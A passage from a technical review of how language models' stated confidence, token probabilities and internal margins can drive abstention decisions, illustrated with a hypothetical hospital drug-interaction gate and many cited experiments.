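Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, using software that abstained whenever the model's stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). For example, at a penalty of 10, an answer given with 0.80 confidence has an expected score of 0.80 − 10 × 0.20 = −1.2, so the software would withhold it. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are normalised so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

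| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

All ten models scored higher with the external threshold, but still below 0, the score for never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because it rarely stated confidence above 0.9, so the software rejected nearly all its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash often stated high confidence in wrong answers, and these passed the threshold.

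Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's decision to answer or abstain matched the one its stated confidence implied. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 62%, compared with 19% for GPT-5-nano. A model that answered everything and always claimed to be certain would have perfect agreement, so high agreement is not evidence of caution. The researchers concede that stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal signal influences that decision.

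### Permission to abstain and the stated threshold

A model may ignore the threshold because the prompt doesn't make clear that abstaining is allowed, because the model doesn't compare the threshold with its chance of being right, or because it has no usable estimate of that chance. Moon tried to separate these explanations using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one from each of three training stages of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

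The main comparison used 500 trivia questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, about facts ranging from well-known to obscure. Each prompt stated a threshold, and abstaining earned that much credit. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the share of questions on which the models abstained. Phi-4 was one of eight extra models outside the main 12.

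| Model | Rule only, 0.5 | Rule only, 0.75 | Rule only, 0.9 | With the line, 0.5 | With the line, 0.75 | With the line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

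An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room to rise, and a model that gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would be correct to abstain at all three thresholds. But Phi-4's rate had plenty of room to rise and went up by only about 3 points. The low estimates would also have to be badly wrong in some cases. With the line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, although 32% of its answers to those questions were right when another prompt made it guess.

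Comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds gives stronger evidence. If the model's estimate of its own chances stays fixed, abstaining at 0.5 and answering at 0.9 is inconsistent. Without the extra line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. Noise could cause some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might change the model's estimate, but neither explanation would make the rule dependable.

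The wording of the rule also mattered more than its threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction with no threshold, which only told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, produced a rate of 55%.

### Giving the model the probability

Moon next gave the model a probability that its answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate one. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model then chose one letter to give the answer or another to abstain. At 70%, it should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. Under either threshold, it should abstain at 20% and answer at 95%.

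This experiment measured probabilities as well as the chosen letter. Moon calculated how far the option probability of "give" fell when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is the average fall where the decision should change, minus the average fall where it should not. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

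The option probabilities in this forced choice therefore barely reflected the threshold, so the problem was not just that the software picked a wrong letter that was narrowly ahead. The result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because they gave considerable weight to both the stated probability and their own P(True) for the answer. The average score rose to 0.182 when the prompt posed the same problem without a real question and answer.

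Larger models sometimes did much better: Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when these two models answered questions themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. A model can therefore apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt without applying one to its own answers.

### Applying the threshold in software

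Moon also tested an external threshold, this time on P(True) instead of stated confidence. The model answered every question, and the software then obtained P(True) for each answer. Using questions with known answers, the software fitted a recalibration curve that converts P(True) into an estimated chance of being right and never falls as P(True) rises. It gave an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold, so a stricter threshold could never increase the number of answers given.

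The table compares this method with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. The score is the average gain over always abstaining, which earns t points per question.

| Threshold | Answered, own decisions | Right among those | Answered, external threshold | Right among those | Score, own decisions | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
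| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

At 0.5, the external threshold was clearly better because it let the models answer far more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers from each method, the difference in accuracy was small and uncertain, so the external threshold was not clearly better at picking out the right answers. At 0.75, the difference in score was also uncertain. At 0.9, the external threshold withheld 96% of the answers and gained almost nothing over never answering.

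These results relied on recalibration with questions from the same mixture as the test. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the software answered 29% of the questions at 0.75 and scored worse than both never answering and the models' own decisions. The same value of P(True) evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. A curve fitted on PopQA made the software too cautious on TriviaQA, which did less harm. A hospital that calibrated its gate on well-documented drugs and used it for new ones would risk the more harmful error of releasing too many answers.

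An external threshold on stated confidence doesn't always select answers better than the model does. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on PopQA, holding the number of answers equal. With GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers selected by stated confidence were wrong, compared with 36% of those the model chose to give under a prompt with rewards and general principles about honesty. With Llama 3 8B, selecting by stated confidence did worse, with 57% of answers wrong compared with 52%.

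### Training a model on stated thresholds

Training might make models follow the threshold if prompting doesn't. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Each training example gave an answer if the recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon then tested the model at these and other thresholds.

The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, but only 17% at the looser threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised that to more than 90%, almost completely removing the learned abstention.

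Few training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model may have learned little more than to abstain when given that number. In a follow-up with four training thresholds, it answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions on individual questions were almost always consistent. But at 0.75 it did no better than if it had never answered, and the sentence asking for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the time.

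Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state a calibrated confidence. Two of the three versions gave 29% for almost every answer, so their confidence was useless for choosing between answers. The original OLMo 3 with an external threshold on P(True) did better than the models trained to abstain. It scored higher than never answering at a threshold of 0.75 but lower at 0.9, which is still well below the drug gate's 0.99. These failures may not extend to other models, since Qwen2.5-7B, in a single training run, learned to beat never answering at 0.75, a threshold not used in its training.

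### Rewarding abstention

The I-CALM experiments seem to conflict with these results, because GPT-5 mini abstained much more when the prompt offered points for abstaining. (An appendix lists this model under the interface name for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear which of the two they used.) The experiments used 14,267 PopQA questions and gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. All the prompts allowed "I don't know", and some added a reward r for it. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) ≥ r, so p must be at least (1 + r)/2.

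| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 31% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 31% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 32% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 35% | 40% |

Offering a reward of 0.2 for abstaining raised abstention by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward raised it by only 4 more, even though the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Moon interprets these figures to mean that whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward. This fits Moon's own results, where naming abstention as a possible reply had a large effect and changing the threshold had almost none. It also fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who varied the penalty for errors but never offered points for abstaining.

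More extreme payoffs also had less effect on GPT-5 mini than they should have. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.70 to 0.994. The share of the model's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

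Adding five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, had a larger effect than changing the size of the reward. With a reward of 0.4, the principles raised abstention from 31% to 44% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 42% to 36%. With the principles in place, however, raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced abstention from 41% to 40%.

Models differ in how strongly they respond to permission to abstain. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. The case study by Kalai and colleagues suggests that some large models may also respond more strongly to a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that large models abstained more as an instructed threshold rose, though not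 as much as the instruction required.

### Checking a gate's threshold

If a hospital tells its model to answer only when it is at least 99% sure, and the model returns UNKNOWN for a third of drug orders, that rate is not evidence that the model is applying the threshold. GPT-5 mini abstained on 35% of questions when the implied threshold was 0.9, yet 40% of its answers were wrong. If it had applied that threshold to accurate probabilities, at most about 10% of its answers would have been wrong.

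The hospital should therefore count errors among the orders that the gate would release, with a separate count for unfamiliar drugs. It can also rerun the orders with stated thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99. If the model escalates an order at 0.90, it should also escalate it at 0.99. Repeating the test with small changes in wording would show whether the model's caution depends on a particular phrase, as it did in Moon's trained models.

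If software applies the threshold, a stricter setting never releases more orders, provided that the answers and confidence scores stay the same. The score must still be checked on the kinds of drugs the gate will handle. For newly approved drugs, the hospital may have too few cases with known answers to establish a 1% error rate. Until it has established that rate, those orders should go to the pharmacist whatever the score.

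## Comparisons of token probabilities with confidence stated in words

To apply the gate's threshold, software compares a score with 0.99. The RiskEval experiments used the model's stated confidence as the score, and Moon used P(True). A hospital could also use the probability of the word SAFE. These scores often differ for the same answer, and results are mixed on which is best.

### How software obtains each score

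The first-token option probability is the score that takes the least compute. The software runs the model once on the question and reads the probability of each listed answer as the first token of the reply. A tokeniser may have separate tokens for "SAFE", "Safe" and "SAFE" with a space before it, so software can add the probabilities of all the spellings of an answer. If these are 0.62, 0.25 and 0.124, the total is 0.994, but a gate that reads only the "SAFE" token without a space would use 0.62 and escalate the order. The space matters because an answer's first token can change depending on whether the answer opens the reply or follows a label such as "Answer:", as Kim and Kang (2026) note in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

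For a longer answer, the software multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_L \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{L-1})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its likelihood is their product, 0.684. Longer answers score lower just because more probabilities are multiplied, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. Neither measure adds up the probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer. If a model puts most of its probability on one answer but splits it among ten phrasings, each phrasing will have a low likelihood.

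The model usually states its confidence in the same reply as the answer. In a variant called top-k, it writes its k best guesses with a probability for each.

P(True) needs a second prompt about the proposed answer. Some researchers use the probability of "True" or "yes" directly, while others, including Guo and colleagues, rescale it against the probability of "False" or "no".

All of these scores need a proposed answer or a list of answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a score that needs only the question. The researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. P(IK) rose when they added relevant source material or hints for solving a maths problem to the prompt. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated there.

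Of these scores, P(IK) comes closest to measuring support, but it forecasts success, which is not quite the same. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether the answer it reached is right. If nearly all pairs with new drugs are safe, an accurate forecast for a model that always answers SAFE would be high, even though the model has no information about the drugs.

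### Early results

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice and true/false questions, and that P(True) worked well on many tasks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, reports that P(True) beat whole-answer likelihood in Kadavath and colleagues' study for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

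Later papers reached conflicting conclusions, which Kim and Kang summarise. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token confidence was better on less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement between samples performed better than stated confidence.

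### First tokens and written answers

First-token probabilities can fail to match the answer a model gives. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*My Answer is C*, 2024) asked six chat models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and told them to reply with only a single letter. They then checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its full reply.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
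|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

A model may begin with "Sure" and choose an option later, or it may decline to choose one. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each. In a drug gate, the same method could record SAFE when the full reply would have said there was no information on the drug.

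The prompt can also shift the first token without shifting the written answer. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token probability on about 85% of opinion questions, while the written answers were spread more evenly. If the prompt for a drug gate includes a sample order that ends in SAFE, the first token might similarly shift toward SAFE. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to changes in the question than first-token choices, except in a model where the two usually agreed.

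Newer models follow format instructions better than these old ones, but the cause persists. Guo and colleagues found in 2026 that Qwen3 models sometimes assigned almost no first-token probability to the listed answers. A hospital can avoid the problem by letting the model write its reply and then reading the probability of the answer word where it occurs.

### The same answer after a different prompt

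Kim and Kang show that the text before an answer can determine whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations. Each model wrote a guess and a probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept both fixed and recalculated only the token score (the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities) after different prompts.

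| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the guess | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the token score measured after the bare question, but worse than the token score measured after the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. Its ECE was similar in both cases, although the average score rose from 0.149 after the bare question, where it was usually too low, to 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was always too high.

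Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence was enough to put the token score slightly ahead of stated confidence on average. A hospital should therefore measure token confidence with the exact prompt its gate uses and set the threshold again whenever it rewrites that prompt. The experiment covers short answers from small models that did not reason before answering.

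### Answer tokens after reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer word depends on the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning ends with "so these drugs are safe together", SAFE is almost certain to come next, whether or not the conclusion is right. The model's overall probability of answering SAFE to question x is an average over every line of reasoning r that it might write:

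$$P(\text{SAFE} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{SAFE} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to SAFE in six runs out of ten and UNSAFE in the other four, and the model then gives a probability of 0.999 to the answer it has reached. The overall probability of SAFE is about 0.60, so the gate should escalate. But a gate that reads the answer token's probability in a single run gets either 0.999 or 0.001 for SAFE, so it will release or block the order instead of escalating.

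In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL-8B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, scores based on answer tokens were often the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, these scores ranked answers less well, even on tests where accuracy improved, and the decline was larger in a version of the model trained to reason. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length did not cause the decline. Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable, as the formula predicts, because the share of runs that end in SAFE estimates the sum.

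Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found the same effect in text. Seven models answered the MMLU questions directly and then after reasoning in steps. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. The ECE rose for five of the seven models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy had improved. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, the ECE rose for all seven, so the increase was not only due to reasoning changing the models' answers.

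One of their examples asks which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model's reasoning wrongly listed bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom. The model still chose bradycardia, which was correct, and gave it a probability about 10 points higher than when it had answered directly, even though the reasoning didn't support that choice. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, while sound reasoning typically led to more than 99%. The answer token's probability can therefore retain some information about whether the reasoning was sound, but a gate would have to detect it within the last few percentage points below 100%.

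*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally overconfident and became more so with deeper reasoning, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy.

### Ratings that need not add up

When a model states its confidence in words, its ratings for competing answers need not sum to one. Softmax still makes the probabilities of the possible digits sum to one at each step, but the number the digits form can be anything. If separate prompts ask how likely a drug pair is to be safe and how likely it is to be unsafe, the model can write "10%" both times. These ratings are incoherent as probabilities, because one of the claims must be true, but they are a possible way to express lack of support for either claim.

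The confidence a model states in incompatible claims can add up to more than 100%. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is, and might put 60% on his being born in 1980 and 60% on his being born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a claim, seeing the claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. They add that this may not be wholly irrational, since the fact that somebody made the claim could count as weak evidence for it.

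To test the idea, they asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions, generated rival answers to each, and added up the P(True) scores of all the candidates. If the model recognised its own ignorance, the total should be close to zero on questions it got wrong. It often was. On other wrongly answered questions, though, the model accepted so many candidates that the mean and the median total were both higher than on questions it got right. (Wrong answers are only a stand-in for missing knowledge here, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin concede.)

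Kim and Kang's results fit this account. When they supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, models gave the reference answer an average of just 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 22% of pairs, they gave the reference answer less. The models did reject obvious mismatches, giving answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of 0.183. They also gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence when it used the dataset's preferred spelling than when it used a listed alias. A gate that asks one model to rate another's answer would therefore have trouble separating correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and its ratings would vary with wording.

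### Dividing by the rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction, DINCo, has the model generate rival claims, called distractors, and rate each one separately. It then divides the rating of the original claim by the total:

$$f(c_0) = \frac{v(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; v(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, v(c)\right)}$$

Here v is the model's rating of a claim, c₀ is the original claim, and the sum is over the distractors. The weight w(c) is small if the distractor c repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original claim. A separate language model estimates these relations. The final score is the average of f and the agreement between sampled answers.

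This brings back a form of normalisation, but the divisor is never below 1, so the correction shrinks ratings that add up to more than 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The table compares it with ordinary rescaling for invented ratings of "safe" and "unsafe", with w equal to 1.

| Rating of "safe" | Rating of "unsafe" | "Safe" after ordinary rescaling | "Safe" after DINCo's division |
|---|---|---|---|
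| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.30 |

In the last row, ordinary rescaling would release an order for which the model rated safety at only 30%, but DINCo's division would not. The first two rows show that DINCo's division still loses information, because strong evidence on both sides and mere suggestibility could produce the same result. Software could keep more of that information by storing the total, 1.8 or 1.2, alongside the corrected score.

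The method assumes that a model is about equally suggestible on all the rival claims. If the model readily accepts "these drugs are safe together" and rejects "these drugs are unsafe together", whatever the drugs are, the ratings might be 0.995 and 0.004. The total is then below 1, so the correction does nothing, and the gate can make its most dangerous error, which is to accept an unsafe combination as safe.

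The gains are considerable when the model also gives high ratings to competing answers. On average, DINCo's ECE was 0.099 lower than the next best method's on TriviaQA, 0.092 lower on SimpleQA and 0.055 lower on claims in generated biographies. With 10 model calls per question, it also outperformed a measure based on agreement among 100 samples. It helped to separate answers that had all received the highest rating. With Qwen3-8B's plain P(True) on TriviaQA, any threshold that accepted a useful share of right answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

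### Eight values

Models tend to reuse a few numbers when they state their confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and state its confidence. Across the whole dataset, the model used eight values, from 60% to 98%, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. They found similar clustering on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

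A gate with a threshold of 0.99 would never release an answer on ratings like these. Lower thresholds give only coarse control over how many cases are rejected. On the film reviews, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of cases left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left 98.7%. Someone who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject about another sixth of the cases to make up a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points.

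Merdjanovska and colleagues use the probabilities of the digits to distinguish between cases with the same written confidence. Suppose the model writes "95", having given the first digit a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8. The expected value of the tens is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88. If the second digit had probabilities of 0.7 for 5, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 0, the expected value of the units is 5.1. The weighted confidence is therefore 93.1%, while another case where the model writes "95" might get 94.6%. The calculation treats the digits as independent because the interface returns probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit that the model wrote. On the film reviews, the method gave 630 distinct values, and rejecting 28.1% of cases was enough to reach 98% accuracy.

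The results below are averages over the four datasets for Qwen3-32B. AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the gate rejects more cases. The last column gives the share of ratings that fall on the five most common values.

| Score | AUROC | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
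| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Two guesses with stated confidence | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Probability of the class label | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Stated digits weighted by probability | 0.670 | not given | 0.736 | 1% |

Agreement between samples has the best AUARC when researchers join the points of the accuracy-rejection curve with straight lines, and the worst when they use steps. Suppose, for example, that a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. The gate can either accept everything, with an accuracy of 0.8, or reject everything, which by convention counts as an accuracy of 1. A straight line between these two points has an area of 0.9 under it, but the gate has no threshold that would reach the points in between. With steps, the accuracy stays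 at 0.8 until the gate rejects everything, so the area is 0.8. Linear interpolation therefore inflates the AUARC of scores with few distinct values, and published rankings that use it can favour stated confidence and sample agreement without justification.

Weighted digits have the highest stepwise AUARC, though their lead over the average of four stated confidences is tiny. They need about a quarter as much computation because the model runs once instead of four times. The method requires an interface that returns token probabilities, and it only refines the confidence the model would have stated. If the model puts most of its probability on 95 for an unfamiliar drug, the weighted figure will also be close to 95.

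The formula for a confidence score can matter when a gate has a strict threshold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes the score from the probabilities of a single digit that the model gives after reasoning. It rescales the probabilities of the ten digits to sum to one, assigns each digit the midpoint of its range, such as 0.95 for 9, and takes the weighted average. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.95, so a gate with a threshold of 0.99 would have to recalibrate it.

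### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran could then measure how well the first-phase confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

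Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without reasoning, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. Kumaran compared two forms of stated confidence with the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option letter. The gap in the table is the AUROC for predicting the decision minus the AUROC for predicting correctness.

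| Score | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, on a ten-step verbal scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Option probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100.)

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while option probabilities predicted both about equally well. Every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones, with differences of 3 to 22 percentage points.

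Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it were only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model reports its estimated chance of being right and abstains whenever that estimate is below 70%. The report would predict the decision perfectly, but would predict correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. On the verbal scale, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

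Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component, a readiness to commit. The test doesn't quite rule out a simpler explanation, that errors in the model's estimate of correctness affect both its stated confidence and its later decision. Such errors would also predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. The difference hardly matters for a gate, because under either explanation part of the stated confidence reflects what the model will do and carries no information about whether it is right.

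The gap also appeared in four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B in thinking mode). It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16. In the models without reasoning, the gap remained when the second prompt was worded more neutrally. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had earlier found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities, and took this as a sign of a richer assessment of the answer's quality. The later results suggest that much of this additional information concerns commitment.

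A hospital might release an order only if the model chooses SAFE over UNKNOWN and also states high confidence. If both come largely from the same readiness to give a definite answer, the second check will tend to pass errors that the first missed, so requiring both adds less protection than it appears to.

### Which score to rank orders by

For a one-word answer without reasoning, the probability of the answer in the gate's own prompt is usually the better choice. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did in Kumaran's multiple-choice tests and, on average, in Kim and Kang's. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) compared methods across 12 models and counted how often each came first. In one comparison, whole-answer probabilities came first 107 times and stated confidence 9 times. Stated confidence was available under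 only one of the four prompt styles, but four times as many first places would still be only 36. Stated confidence is sometimes better, as for Qwen3-32B in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, where its AUROC was 0.661 against 0.623 for probability.

Token probabilities largely lose their advantage over stated confidence when the model reasons before answering. In reasoning models, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in 4 of the 7 cases where Kumaran could compare the two. If the hospital has the resources for several complete runs, each with its own reasoning, agreement between them is a better-supported measure, at least in Welch and colleagues' tests on images. The accuracy–rejection curves show that agreement among only four samples is too coarse for a strict threshold.

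If the interface returns only text, confidence must be estimated from what the model states or from repeated runs. A version of DINCo for this case prompts the model to list rival answers and write a numerical confidence for each. P(True) suits long answers with many possible wordings, where the likelihood of one wording is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct, but it needs a second prompt and access to token probabilities.

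All these rankings separate right answers from wrong ones, mostly on the kinds of questions the models often encounter. As in the example of the ten drug pairs, the hospital would have to test separately whether a score drops for unfamiliar questions.

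## Studies of the model's internal states

All the scores compared so far come from the model's output, either as the probability of a token or as a number the model writes. A hospital that runs its own model can also examine the model's internal states. If those states indicate that the model lacks support for its answer, the hospital could read this from them directly, even when the model gives SAFE a high probability.

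### The commit–abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure how strongly a model favours answering over abstaining just before it writes its first token. They treat 17 tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" or "Cannot be determined" as abstaining tokens, and all others as answering tokens. The commit–abstain margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens, z_c, minus the highest among the abstaining tokens, z_a. When the margin is positive, the model's most likely first token is an answering token.

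Because softmax preserves the gaps between logits, the margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities:

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a = \log\frac{p_c}{p_a}$$

In the earlier example with three permitted answers, the weakly supported drug pair had logits of 2 for SAFE and 1 for UNKNOWN, a margin of 1. Its probabilities were 0.73 and 0.27, and the logarithm of their ratio is also 1. The strongly supported pair had logits of 12 and 1, a margin of 11. An engineer can calculate the margin from the two probabilities, unless an output mask forbids the abstaining tokens or the interface's list of top tokens omits them.

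Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half of the questions were unanswerable. In KUQ, these are questions nobody knows the answer to, such as questions about the future. In SQuAD 2.0, the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, the answer requires several documents, one of which is missing. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time, so the first token predicted the reply much better than it did in the older chat models that began with "Sure".

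The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and datasets. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

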